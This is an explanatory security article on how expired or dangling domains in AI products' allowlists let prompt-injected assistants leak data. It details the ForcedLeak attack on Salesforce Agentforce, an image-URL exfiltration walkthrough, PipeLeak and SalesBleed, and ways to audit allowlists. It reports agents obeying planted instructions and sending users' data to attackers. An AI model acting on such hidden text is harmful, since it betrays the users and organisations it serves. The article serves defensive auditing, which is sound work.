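# Expired and dangling domains in the allowlists of AI products

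## Domain names, allowlists and how an AI assistant can leak data

An allowlist is a list of domain names that a product may contact, load content from or link to; the product blocks everything else. Many AI assistants and agents have one because they handle private data and also read text written by strangers. If a stranger's text tricks the system into giving data away, the list limits where the data can go. This protection depends on each name staying under the control of whoever held it when it was listed. An owner can stop paying for a name, after which anyone may buy it, or can leave a subdomain pointing to a rented server that someone else can claim. In both cases, the product still allows the name.

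### Names, registrations and records

In `photos.example.com`, the top-level domain is `com`, and the registrable domain is `example.com`, the part that somebody registers and pays for. The full name is a subdomain, which the owner of `example.com` created by adding the label `photos`. The owner can create as many subdomains as the business needs without asking anyone.

Counting dots does not always identify the registrable domain. *DNS Terminology* (Hoffman and Fujiwara, 2024), a glossary for the domain name system (DNS), defines a "public suffix" as a domain under which third parties can register names. Nothing in a name shows whether it is a public suffix, but software can look it up in Mozilla's Public Suffix List. For example, `com.au` is a public suffix, so the registrable domain in `photos.example.com.au` is `example.com.au`, which has three labels. Under another rule in the glossary,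 comparisons work on whole labels, so `badexample.com` is not a subdomain of `example.com`. Allowlist code that only compares the ends of the two strings will let it through.

In a domain registration, the registrant holds the rights to the name, the registrar sells the registration, and the registry keeps the database for the whole top-level domain. ICANN is the non-profit that coordinates the naming system. According to its *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023), there are more than two thousand accredited registrars, and the registrant's agreement with its registrar sets the fees and renewal terms. Names under country codes such as `.uk` generally go through separate operators. "Buying" a domain is closer to leasing it, because the registration runs for a fixed term and lapses if nobody renews it.

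A domain name's registration determines who controls it, and its DNS records determine where it leads. A company other than the registrar may manage those records. ICANN's *Domain Name Industry* lists "DNS hosts" as a separate trade, although many registrars include the service. An A record gives the numeric address of a server, and an AAAA record gives an address in the newer, longer format. A CNAME record makes one name an alias of another, so a lookup that reaches it starts again at the target name, which may well belong to another company. If a firm makes `photos.example.com` a CNAME for a name at its cloud provider, the provider decides which machine answers. NS records assign a whole branch of the name to a set of name servers, which then answer lookups for every name in that branch.

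### From a hidden instruction to a line in a server log

An assistant built on a large language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents it reads as one run of text. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material that the assistant will read, and the assistant follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a CV containing hidden text that tells a recruiter's model to approve the applicant for interview. Unlike database software, which can keep instructions and data apart, a language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, and David C concludes that developers may never fully fix the problem.

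A bad hire is one possible result. Allowlists address a different one, exfiltration, which means sending data out of a system to someone who should not have it. A common method uses a picture.

Suppose a property manager uses an AI assistant to keep up with tenants' email. An attacker who owns `example.net` emails the manager and includes instructions for the assistant in white text on a white background. The attacker tells the assistant to find the latest door code in the mailbox and end its answer with an image whose address is `example.net/dot.png?d=` followed by the code.

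The manager asks for a summary of the day's mail. The product passes the text of the message, including the hidden paragraph, to the model. The model writes the summary and ends it with an image whose address is `example.net/dot.png?d=4471`. When the manager's browser displays the answer, it automatically requests that address from the server at example.net. Web servers commonly log the addresses that visitors request, so the attacker can open the log and read 4471. This works even if there is no image at that address, and the manager sees at most a broken-image icon.

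The attack did not require the user to click anything. Microsoft (2025) describes the same mechanism and notes that the stolen text can also be placed in the URL's path or subdomain, encoded so that it looks like gibberish. An ordinary link also works if the user clicks it. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* documents the image version in Anthropic's Claude, which turned image markup in the model's output into a live image until Anthropic added a mitigation.

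Microsoft divides the defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. Probabilistic defences, such as a classifier that looks for injected instructions, make an attack less likely to succeed. Deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. David C likewise advises developers to put more weight on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. An allowlist is one such safeguard. It blocks the request to example.net even if the hidden paragraph has not been recognised as an attack.

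### Who enforces the list

Where the assistant's answers appear on a web page, the usual tool is a Content Security Policy (CSP), a header that tells a browser from which sources a page may load images, scripts and other content. The product's server sends the header along with the page, and the user's browser enforces it. In the property manager's case the header might read:

`Content-Security-Policy: img-src example.com`

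Here `example.com` belongs to a photo-hosting firm that the company pays to store pictures of its flats. Under W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the working draft of the standard, the browser compares an image's address with the `img-src` list before requesting the image. If nothing matches, it reports a network error and sends no request. The check must come before the request because the request itself leaks the data.

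Some details of the matching bear on an audit:

- A plain entry, `example.com`, covers that host alone. A wildcard entry, `*.example.com`, matches every subdomain at any depth, including subdomains that nobody had thought of when they wrote it.
- Each kind of content has its own directive. If a policy has no `img-src`, the browser falls back on `default-src`, and if that is missing as well, images may load from anywhere.
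- The browser also tests the destination when an allowed site redirects an image request elsewhere. This answers a weakness that OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out in cruder lists, which look only at the first domain and miss where the link ends up.

Agents that run code need a different safeguard, because commands such as `curl`, which fetches a web address, don't go through a browser. These agents often run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where an egress allowlist controls outgoing network traffic. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, sandboxed shell commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the hostname of each connection against a list of permitted domains. The list starts empty. When a command needs a new domain, the user can approve it for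 the session or choose not to be asked again, which keeps the domain on the list for later sessions.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a similar control for the cloud version of Codex, the company's coding agent. Internet access is off while the agent works unless the user turns it on, and the user can then restrict it to chosen domains. Another setting blocks every type of web request except GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which ordinarily fetch information instead of submitting it. This setting would stop the attack in OpenAI's documentation, where a hidden instruction makes the agent upload the latest code change with a POST request, but the door code would still leak because an image request is a GET and the secret is part of the image's address.

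Neither kind of list checks the part of the address that holds the secret. A CSP entry can specify a host and a path but not a query string. By default, Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it can check only the hostname. The protection therefore depends on the domain name, and vendors rely on it heavily. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says that sandboxing fully isolates even a successful prompt injection. *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), from the security vendor PromptArmor, calls the domain allowlist the primary defence against this sort of theft by an agent. W3C, by contrast, recommends CSP as a second layer behind other protections against injected content.

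### What the list stores

An allowlist has a weakness: it records a domain's name but not the owner who was trusted. The property company added `example.com` because it had a contract with the photo host, but the entry doesn't record the contract, the firm or the date. OpenAI's preset list for Codex also consists only of domain names, about seventy of them. If a domain's owner changes, the domain still matches its entry on the list. The trust that people and systems still place in a domain after its owner has changed is called residual trust.

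Other safeguards do little to catch a change in a domain's ownership. Encryption does not help, because certificate authorities issue ordinary website certificates to whoever controls the name at the time, and a new owner can get one as easily as the old. Claude Code's proxy checks where an allowed name leads and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses, such as the user's own machine. This check does not stop a connection to a stranger's server on the public internet. OpenAI takes a different approach to links in ChatGPT, which fetches an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already found that exact address in public. An address containing a door code is unlikely to qualify, whoever owns the domain.

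Allowlists can also fail without a domain changing owner. PromptArmor warns about `docs.google.com`, where an attacker can collect data through a Google Form, and about `*.amazonaws.com`, which matches storage that any Amazon cloud customer, including an attacker, can create. Those entries were too broad from the start, and a careful reviewer could have caught them when they were added. Expired and dangling domains are harder to catch in review because the entry was sound when someone added it.

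**The registrable domain expires.** The photo host goes out of business and nobody renews `example.com`, which becomes an expired domain. After waiting periods that vary by registry, it may return to public sale. If a new party registers it, this is called a re-registration. The new registrant sets all the DNS records and so controls example.com and every subdomain of it, including ones that never existed before. If the attacker from the earlier example buys the domain, they only need to change the hidden paragraph so that it asks for an image from `example.com/dot.png?d=`. Because example.com is on the list, the browser sends the door code. *ForcedLeak* (Willison, 2025) describes how researchers in 2025 received customer data from Salesforce's Agentforce by registering an expired domain that was still in its CSP.

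**A subdomain's record still points to something others can claim.** In this case, the photo host still renews its domain. Two years ago it ran a promotion at `promo.example.com`, with a CNAME to `promo-flats.cloudhost.example` at a cloud provider. When the promotion ended, someone deleted the cloud resource but forgot the CNAME. The CNAME is now a dangling DNS record, one that still points to a resource its owner has given up. If the provider lets a new customer take the name `promo-flats`, that customer controls what `promo.example.com` serves, which is called a subdomain takeover. A and NS records can dangle too. An A record may hold an address that the provider has since assigned to someone else, and NS records may name a DNS host where the owner has closed the account.

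The CSP in the example would protect against this, since its entry covers only `example.com`. If the entry were `*.example.com`, the browser would send the door code to `promo.example.com`, because it compares the name in the image's address with the list and ignores where a CNAME points.

An outsider who takes over a subdomain usually gets much less than one who buys the whole domain, because they control only that name, or that branch if they took it over through NS records. But the takeover doesn't change the domain's registration, so an auditor who checks only registration data will approve the allowlist entry. An auditor who checks only for abandoned cloud resources can miss an expired domain, because its new owner may have set up working DNS records.

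One entry can also have both faults. A CNAME or NS record for a subdomain of example.com may point to a name under a third company's domain, and that domain can expire while example.com remains registered. Whoever re-registers the expired domain gains control of the subdomain without needing access to the photo host's registration or cloud accounts. An audit therefore also has to check the registration of the domain each record points to.

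## ForcedLeak: an expired domain in Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their customers and sales. Its Agentforce platform lets those companies build AI agents that read and act on those records. On 25 September 2025, Noma Security, an AI agent security firm, published an attack called ForcedLeak, in which an attacker fills in a public web form and an agent later sends CRM data to the attacker's server. Salesforce's Content Security Policy should have blocked the transfer, but it still allowed a domain whose registration had lapsed, which Noma had bought for $5.

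### The form, the request and the image

Noma first tested whether the agent would stay on the subject of sales by asking it what colour red and yellow make. The agent answered "Orange", which Noma took as a sign of "insufficient context boundaries". The answer was harmless, so the test shows little by itself, but it suggested that the agent would follow instructions unrelated to its job.

The researchers then needed a place to put such instructions. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company use a form to collect details from website visitors or people at a trade show, and it saves each submission in the CRM as a lead (a possible customer). Most of the form's fields are too small for an attack. First name and company hold 40 characters each, and last name and email hold 80 each. Noma chose the Description field, which holds 42,000. The text Noma eventually put there was only about 400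 characters long, so it would have fit in a field a hundredth of that size.

Injected text in a lead does nothing until someone asks the agent about that lead. Noma wrote a request that an employee might type, asking the agent to check the lead named Alice Bob, answer their questions, and draft an email to them with the results. This wording suits the attack because the injected text consists of questions, and the employee has told the agent to answer them. A real attacker cannot choose what the employee types. Noma called its request the "final optimized prompt" and did not report how often the attack worked, either with this request or with a vaguer one such as "summarise this lead".

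The Description field contained four numbered items. The first three were questions about how many leads there were, what colour red and yellow make, and what email addresses the leads had, with any spaces to be written as `%20`, the code for a space in a web address. The fourth was an instruction to end the message with a "preview image", and it included the image's HTML. The image's address was `cdn.my-salesforce-cms.com/c.png?n=` followed by a placeholder for the email addresses. The model itself, rather than template software, replaced the placeholder with the addresses. Noma also gave the image the alternative text "Customer Logo", which browsers usually display when an image fails to load, so the employee would have seen a harmless label.

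When the answer appeared on screen, the browser requested the image using a URL that contained the email addresses. Noma's server, which ran on Amazon's Lightsail hosting service, logged each request, extracted the data from the URL and notified the researchers. The Hacker News (2025) describes the data as leaving "in the form of a PNG image", which could mislead anyone searching logs for traces of the attack, because the data was in the image's URL rather than in the image itself.

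In the published demonstration, Noma extracted only email addresses, from a system where it had switched on Web-to-Lead for the research. Noma also lists sales pipeline data and internal communications as at risk, which is a fair extrapolation because the attacker could ask for any record the agent can read. Noma's report does not demonstrate its further claim that attackers can manipulate CRM records.

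### What the image rule allowed

Any browser that loads a page receives its CSP, so reading the policy takes no inside access. Noma published the image rule in full. Its first three entries are `'self'`, which means the page's own site, and `data:` and `blob:`, which cover images embedded in the page or created in the browser. The other 22 entries are host patterns, which the table groups by the company that appears to own each name.

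| Apparent owner | Host patterns |
|---|---|
| Slack, a Salesforce subsidiary (12) | `*.slack.com`, `*.slack-edge.com`, `*.slack-edge-gov.com`, `*.slack-edge.mil`, `*.slack-imgs.com`, `slack-imgs.com`, `slack-imgs.mil`, `slack-imgs-gov.com`, `slack-imgs-gov-dev.com`, `slack-imgs-mil-dev.com`, `slack-gov-dev.com`, `slack-mil-dev.com` |
| Salesforce (7) | `*.salesforce.com`, `*.force.com`, `*.vf.force.com`, `*.my-salesforce.com`, `*.my-salesforce-cms.com`, `*.salesforce-experience.com`, `*.sfdcstatic.com` |
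| Other companies (3) | `*.amazonaws.com`, `*.cloudinary.com`, `*.twimg.com` |

These patterns cover 20 registrable domains, all of which have to be kept renewed. Only the US military can use the two under `.mil`, but an outsider could buy any of the 18 under `.com` if its registration lapsed. Nothing in the name of the expired `my-salesforce-cms.com` makes it look more suspicious than `my-salesforce.com`. A reviewer looking for suspicious names would probably have questioned Cloudinary, an image-hosting company, well before a name containing "salesforce".

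The list looks like Salesforce's standard one, since it contains no customer's domain. That fits Noma's statement that ForcedLeak affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead enabled. One missed renewal exposed all of these customers, and they had no control over it.

The entry for the expired domain was a wildcard, `*.my-salesforce-cms.com`, so it matched any subdomain the new owner created. Noma needed a subdomain because a CSP wildcard does not match the bare domain, and it chose `cdn`. The same limitation would explain why the rule lists both `slack-imgs.com` and `*.slack-imgs.com`.

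A narrower entry would not have protected Salesforce, because the buyer of a domain can put a server at the bare domain or any subdomain. If the policy had allowed only `cdn.my-salesforce-cms.com`, for example, the buyer could have created that host. The wildcard did let the buyer put the stolen text in the subdomain itself, where a filter that removed everything after the question mark in an address would have missed it.

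### Whether the attack needed the expired domain

Noma wrote that exfiltration "would have been impossible" without bypassing the CSP. Martin (2025) repeats this in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* and attributes it to Noma. To exfiltrate data through an image that loads automatically, the attacker did need a host that the CSP allowed, but an outsider could have used another host on the same allowlist without buying a domain.

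The rule also allowed `*.amazonaws.com`, which covers storage areas, called buckets, that any Amazon customer can create in Amazon's S3 service. Each bucket has its own host name, and S3 can log requests for the bucket's owner, including the part of the URL after the question mark. An attacker could therefore have used Noma's text and changed only `cdn.my-salesforce-cms.com` to a bucket's host name. The policy would have allowed the request, and the browser would have sent the email addresses. Salesforce's default headers accept content only over encrypted connections, according to its developer guide, but a bucket would have met this requirement because Amazon supplies the certificate for its bucket names.

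Noma does not report trying the Amazon route, so this is an inference from the published policy and how S3 works. A similar attack did work against the email assistant Superhuman AI. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a hidden instruction that made the assistant send the contents of dozens of messages to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman's CSP allowed images from `docs.google.com`, and Google Forms stores data that reaches it in an ordinary image request. The attacker needed only a Google account, not an expired domain.

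The entries for Cloudinary and `twimg.com`, Twitter's image host, are less obvious routes. Both hosts serve files that outsiders upload, but uploading a file does not by itself let the uploader see requests for it.

An image rule also does not cover links that a user clicks, or email. The employee in Noma's scenario had asked for an email to the lead, whose address the attacker had typed into the form. If the draft contained the list of email addresses and the employee sent it without reading it closely, the data would have left without an image. "Impossible" is therefore too strong, although both routes are less dangerous than the image attack because they depend on an employee's mistake.

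Even if Salesforce had renewed `my-salesforce-cms.com` on time, an attacker could probably have used an Amazon bucket instead. An auditor would have needed two different checks to catch both entries. A registration check would have caught `my-salesforce-cms.com` but passed `*.amazonaws.com`, because Amazon keeps its registration current. Catching the Amazon entry would have required a check for hosts that rent out names to the public, which would have missed the expired domain.

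One argument for giving the expired domain more weight is stealth. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports that the attack had a good chance of going unnoticed because the data went to a domain that Salesforce trusted. A name that looks like the vendor's own would attract little attention in a company's network logs, but an Amazon bucket name might not attract much either, because so many products use Amazon's servers.

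Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak, an attack Aim Labs had found earlier in a Microsoft product. In this view, the injected instruction is the lasting problem, and data leaves by whatever route the product allows. Aim Labs had its own discovery to promote, but the Superhuman case and the Amazon entry both support Ravia's point.

### Salesforce's response

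Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July. In August, Salesforce announced in two notices in its *Security Advisories* that various standard Agentforce actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password, would require a person's confirmation. It gave prompt injection as the reason and did not mention Noma. Salesforce began enforcing a list of "Trusted URLs" for its agents on 8 September, 42 days after Noma's report, according to the timeline in Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

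ForcedLeak has a published severity score of 9.4 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is in the "critical" band. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* gives an initial score of 9.1, also critical, and does not explain the revision. The score covers the whole chain from the form to the server log, so it does not measure how severe an expired allowlist entry is on its own.

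One of Salesforce's two repairs was to take back control of `my-salesforce-cms.com`, which closed the route that Noma had used. Hackread reports that it had done so by 8 September. Willison instead writes that Salesforce audited and corrected its CSP header. Both accounts may be right, because a company can recover a domain and also delete the entry for it. If Salesforce deleted the entry, the domain no longer affects Agentforce's image rule, but if it only recovered the domain, this route stays closed only while Salesforce keeps the domain renewed. Neither account covers what happened to `*.amazonaws.com`.

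The other fix, Trusted URLs enforcement, is broader. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that an administrator must now approve any external URL before an agent can generate or call it. Administrators already used the Trusted URLs feature to add hosts to the CSP, although Willison describes the mechanism as new. Salesforce began applying the same list to what its agents write.

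According to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, when an agent's answer appears in the Salesforce web app, the software replaces each URL that is not on the trusted list with a placeholder. The browser never receives the attacker's address, so it can't send a request there. The filter covers links, images, and URLs inside HTML and CSS. It should also stop the Amazon version of ForcedLeak, unless the customer has put an Amazon host on the list.

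In an alert quoted by The Hacker News, Salesforce called the filter a "defense-in-depth control" for use "after a successful prompt injection". The agent may still obey the text in the form, and the filter only limits where the result can go.

The filter also relies on a list of domains, so an expired domain could defeat it too. If a customer had approved the domain, the damage would be limited to that customer, whereas the lapse of `my-salesforce-cms.com` affected many customers. The damage might extend beyond the AI features, because each entry applies to the customer's whole Salesforce system, as TechNadu points out. Salesforce's own addresses pass by default, so the company still has to keep every domain covered by that default registered.

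Customers can still add entries that are too broad. PromptArmor warns them against wildcards that cover sites with user-generated content. Yet Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, a setup guide for one of its newer agents, uses `https://docs.google.com` as the example of an address to add. The same host received the stolen email in the Superhuman case. Customers who keep documents at Google need the entry, but an attacker with a Google Form could use it too.

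Noma did not say when `my-salesforce-cms.com` expired, so outsiders cannot tell whether the policy allowed an available domain for a few weeks or for years. Noma also did not say who had held the registration before, although SecurityWeek calls it a Salesforce domain. In its statement to several news outlets, Salesforce mentioned its patches and the difficulty of prompt injection, but not the domain.

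It is also unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw. Noma described only its own proof of concept. Salesforce did not address the question in its statement, and its list of advisories up to 2 October 2025 has no entry for ForcedLeak. In June 2025, by contrast, Salesforce responded to press reports about a different component by saying it had found no evidence of exploitation. The omission may mean nothing, but customers cannot take it as evidence that no one exploited ForcedLeak. Noma's purchase of the domain proves only that no one else held it at that moment. An earlier buyer could have used it and let it lapse again. Noma advised customers to search their existing leads for submissions with odd instructions or formatting, which could reveal an attempt regardless of the domain it used.

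### Later attacks on Agentforce

In April 2026 Capsule Security, another security company, published an attack on Agentforce called PipeLeak. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), the attack starts like ForcedLeak. The attacker puts instructions in a public lead form, and an employee later asks the agent to review the lead. The agent then calls the function `GetLeadsInformation` and emails what it finds to the attacker. Capsule showed that an attacker could extract many leads with a single form.

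PipeLeak sent the data out by email, so it did not depend on the URL allowlist, and even a perfect audit of that list would not have stopped it. The attacker did not need the browser to load anything or a URL in the answer to pass the filter. *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security firm Adversa AI, reports that data could still leave by email after Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs. It reports this only for custom sub-agents, which customers build themselves.

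Salesforce and Capsule disagreed about who was at fault. Salesforce accepted that the injection worked but called the route by which data left "configuration-specific", since customers can require a person to approve an agent's actions. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and blamed insecure defaults. According to Adversa AI, Agentforce's built-in email actions require approval by default, but custom actions require it only if the customer turns that setting on. Salesforce had advised customers in August 2025 to turn it on for sensitive custom actions.

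Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that Salesforce patched PipeLeak but doesn't describe the change. Adversa AI reports that Salesforce disputes any fault in the platform itself. A customer with custom email actions would do better to check the approval setting than to rely on the reported patch.

In September 2026, Zenity Labs published a set of weaknesses called SalesBleed, in which the attack again started from Web-to-Lead. According to 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, an attacker could extract CRM data without a click from any user and post phishing messages to Slack through Agentforce. Salesforce has since fixed the problem. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the data left through DNS. In such a leak, the secret forms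 part of a name under a domain that the attacker owns. Looking up the name sends the secret to the attacker's name server, even if no web request follows. An allowlist can stop this only if the product checks the name before looking it up.

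## Listing every domain an AI product trusts

The expired domain in ForcedLeak was in a CSP header, which anyone who loads the page can read. AI products also keep lists of trusted domains in other places, and some of these lists are visible only to an administrator or a single user. An auditor has to collect all the lists before checking the domains on them.

### Where to look

A connector links an assistant to an outside service, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such links. A sign-in redirect list holds the addresses to which an identity provider, such as Google or Okta, may send a user's browser after login. The browser carries a one-time code to that address, so an expired domain on the list could expose accounts as well as documents.

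| Place | Who usually maintains it | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| CSP header | Vendor, sometimes with additions by the customer's administrator | Load each part of the product and copy the header from the browser's developer tools |
| Filter on links and images in the model's output | Vendor or administrator | Settings page or configuration file |
| Sandbox egress allowlist | Vendor for the preset, administrators and users for additions | Vendor's documentation, then the settings of every environment or repository |
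| Hosts that a web-fetch tool contacts without asking | Vendor | Documentation, or ask the tool to fetch a page and see whether it requests permission |
| Sites that a browser extension trusts | Vendor | The extension's `manifest.json` file, under `host_permissions` and `externally_connectable` |
| Connector endpoints | Administrators and users | Connector settings, and files such as `.mcp.json` in a code repository |
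| Sign-in redirect list | Whoever registered the application with the identity provider | The application's settings at the identity provider |

The allowlist for Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running AI agents on a code repository, is in the workflow file. According to GitHub's *Network Permissions*, the list limits the agent's connections and also filters its output, replacing any link to an unlisted domain with "(redacted)". The filter keeps working if someone turns the firewall off. The workflow file doesn't name every trusted domain, because an entry such as `python` stands for a group of domains and each AI engine also has built-in defaults. GitHub publishes those defaults in an open-source file, `domains.go`.

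Lists that users maintain take the most work to collect. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains that each cloud environment for Claude Code has its own list of allowed domains, and that administrators cannot push one list to all of them. Administrators can share an environment that has a standard list, but members can still create their own environments, so an auditor has to ask each member. GitHub lets repository administrators add domains for its coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, unless the organisation's owner turns this off. GitHub's code-review tool has a separate list. For Codex, PromptArmor points to the "Agent Internet Access" settings of each cloud environment, and to the `managed_config.toml` file for the version that runs on a user's computer.

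Users add some entries on other companies' instructions. CodeRabbit, a code-review service, tells customers to add its domains to their Claude Code environments. A customer who cancels the service has to remember to remove the domains.

### Connections that bypass the list

Even a complete copy of an egress allowlist can miss domains that the product contacts. OpenAI says that Codex runs setup scripts with full internet access before the agent starts, so the inventory should include every domain that those scripts download from. GitHub's firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not setup steps or MCP servers. In Claude Code's cloud environments, connector traffic goes through Anthropic's servers and bypasses the environment's allowlist.

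By November 2026 Anthropic had added another exception, network secrets. A user stores an API key with the hosts it is for, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the key to requests to those hosts, so the agent can use the key without seeing it. Sessions can reach these hosts even if they aren't on the environment's list. If one of the domains expired and someone else registered it, the new owner would receive the key with the next request, so an auditor should collect these hosts early.

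### How much an entry matches

The same allowlist entry covers different names in different products. Docker's *Policies* describes sandboxes for coding agents in which a plain entry covers one host, as in a CSP. The documentation for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, uses a leading dot to include subdomains, while GitHub includes them automatically.

| Enforced by | What `example.com` matches | How to include subdomains |
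|---|---|---|
| Browser, from a CSP | That host only | `*.example.com`, which does not match `example.com` itself |
| Docker sandboxes | That host only | `*.example.com`, which does not match `example.com` itself |
| Kiro, custom list | That host only | `.example.com`, which also matches `example.com` |
| GitHub's coding agent, custom list | The host and every subdomain | Automatic |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | The host and every subdomain | Automatic |

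Someone who copies names from a GitHub list into a spreadsheet and later reads `example.com` as a single host will not look for dangling subdomains. The documentation can also mislead. GitHub gives `raw.githubusercontent.com` as an example of a subdomain that the entry `github.com` allows, but the two names belong to different registrable domains.

Faulty code can make an entry match even more domains. Claude Code's WebFetch tool could contact certain trusted domains without asking the user. NIST's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, published in February 2026, describes a flaw in how versions before 1.0.111 recognised those domains. The code used `startsWith()`, which tests only whether one piece of text begins with another. Because `modelcontextprotocol.io` was trusted, `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com` passed too. Anyone who owns `example.com` can create that subdomain for free, and the tool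 would have sent requests there without the user's consent. The flaw has a severity score of 7.1 out of 10.

A registration check would not have found this flaw, because it could be exploited even while `modelcontextprotocol.io` belonged to its rightful owner. The flaw is the reverse of the earlier mistake, in which code that compares only the ends of names accepts `badexample.com`.

An auditor can test for both by adding a domain they own to the list and having the agent request four names: the domain, a subdomain, a longer name that ends with the same letters, and a longer name that begins with them. The first request should succeed and the last two should fail. The subdomain result should match the product's rule for subdomains. If the vendor sets the list and users can't change it, as with WebFetch, the auditor can instead have the agent request a trusted name followed by the auditor's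 own domain.

### Sorting OpenAI's list for Codex

The "Common dependencies" preset for Codex listed 71 domain names in a May 2026 copy of OpenAI's page. The Chinese version of the page, *智能体互联网访问*, listed the same 71 in September 2026. OpenAI says it will update the list, so an audit should start from the current page.

The page does not specify whether an entry includes subdomains. Entries probably do, because Python packages are downloaded from `files.pythonhosted.org` and the list has only `pythonhosted.org`. Four of the 71 names, such as `packages.microsoft.com`, are subdomains of other names on the list, so the list depends on 67 registrations.

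A reviewer can first sort the names by who controls them and whether the service still exists. None of the 71 domains belongs to OpenAI. Salesforce could have kept the domain in ForcedLeak from expiring by paying a renewal fee, but OpenAI cannot renew any of these registrations and can only remove an entry after something goes wrong.

Most of the names belong to live services run by other organisations, such as `debian.org` and `pypi.org`. Some, including `github.com`, also let the public upload content, a separate weakness that an expiry check does not detect.

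At least two names belong to services that have closed. RubyForge, which hosted software projects written in the Ruby language, shut down on 15 May 2014, according to FreshPorts' *rubygem-rubyforge*, a record of a package for the FreeBSD operating system. FreeBSD deleted the package that September. In a Red Hat Bugzilla entry, a maintainer of Fedora, a version of Linux, also concluded that the equivalent package no longer had a purpose. The maintainer listed the other packages that still used it and reported asking one project to drop its RubyForge support.

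Yet `rubyforge.org` is on the Codex list. Willison described the allowlist setting when OpenAI introduced it in June 2025, so whoever added RubyForge did so at least eleven years after it closed. The most likely explanation is that the name came from an older list. InfoQ's *RubyGems.org Replaces RubyForge as Gem Host* reports that in 2010 `gems.rubyforge.org` began pointing to RubyGems.org, which replaced RubyForge as a package host. Software that used the old address therefore kept working, and nobody had to correct it.

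Companies also seem to copy allowlists from one another's AI products. The default list for Kiro, on a page updated in October 2026, contains all 71 domains on OpenAI's list, including `rubyforge.org`, plus two Amazon domains. Either one company copied the other or both used the same source.

The other closed service is JCenter, a library of Java packages at `jcenter.bintray.com`. Its owner, JFrog, promised in April 2021 to keep it available "as a read-only repository indefinitely", according to JFrog's *Into the Sunset on May 1st*. JFrog closed it a little over three years later. JFrog's *JCenter Sunset on August 15th, 2024* (2024) lists five planned outages, lasting one to 24 hours, before the final date. Such outages alert developers whose software still downloads from the service, but not someone who only has the name on an allowlist, because an unused entry never produces an error.

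JFrog kept the domain and announced that it would redirect requests for `jcenter.bintray.com` to Maven Central, the main repository of Java packages. An old project that still uses the JCenter address may therefore need the allowlist entry, and the redirect is safe as long as JFrog keeps `bintray.com` registered.

A service's retirement is a reason to check its domain, but it doesn't prove that anyone can take the domain over. The former operator of RubyForge, or a successor, may still be renewing `rubyforge.org`, and only registration data can show whether that is so. Two other names on the list are also worth checking because they are old addresses of services that have moved. Continuum Analytics, which used `continuum.io`, renamed itself Anaconda in 2017, and `pypi.python.org` is the former address of Python's package index.

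### The same old names at Anthropic and GitHub

Anthropic publishes the default allowlist for Claude Code's cloud environments. GitHub publishes the recommended allowlist for its coding agent in a reference for network administrators (in German, *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*). Each of these allowlists has about three times as many entries as OpenAI's.

| | Codex | Claude Code cloud | GitHub's coding agent |
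|---|---|---|---|
| Date of copy | September 2026 | July 2026 | August 2026 |
| Entries | 71 | 202 | 216 |
| Registrable domains | 67 | 84 | 101 |
| Wildcard entries | 0 | 14 | 6 |
| RubyForge | `rubyforge.org` | `rubyforge.org`, `www.rubyforge.org` | `gems.rubyforge.org` |
| JCenter | `jcenter.bintray.com` | `jcenter.bintray.com` | `jcenter.bintray.com` |
| Continuum | `continuum.io` | `continuum.io` | `repo.continuum.io` |

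The number of entries in an allowlist is a poor guide to the work of checking their registrations. Anthropic lists individual hosts, so it has twelve entries under `github.com` and `githubusercontent.com`, where OpenAI has two. Checking Anthropic's 202 entries takes only 17 more lookups than checking OpenAI's 71. Working out the registrable domains also reveals names that are easy to misread. Anthropic's July list had `browser-intake-us5-datadoghq.com`, which looks like part of `datadoghq.com` but has hyphens where a subdomain would have dots, so it is a separate registration with its own renewal.

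Anthropic and GitHub both include some of their own hostnames in their lists. Anthropic had six in July, under three registrable domains. GitHub has many more, including twenty storage accounts with names such as `productionresultssa0.blob.core.windows.net`. Microsoft holds the registration of `windows.net`, so nothing GitHub does will make it lapse. Those entries need the checks for abandoned cloud resources, to find out whether GitHub still has the accounts.

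GitHub's list is narrower than Anthropic's in one respect. Four of its entries under `storage.googleapis.com`, where any Google Cloud customer can store files, also specify a path such as `/pub-packages/`, while Anthropic allows the whole host. GitHub also limits one entry for `www.microsoft.com` to a path, but that entry is redundant because the list also includes the host without a path.

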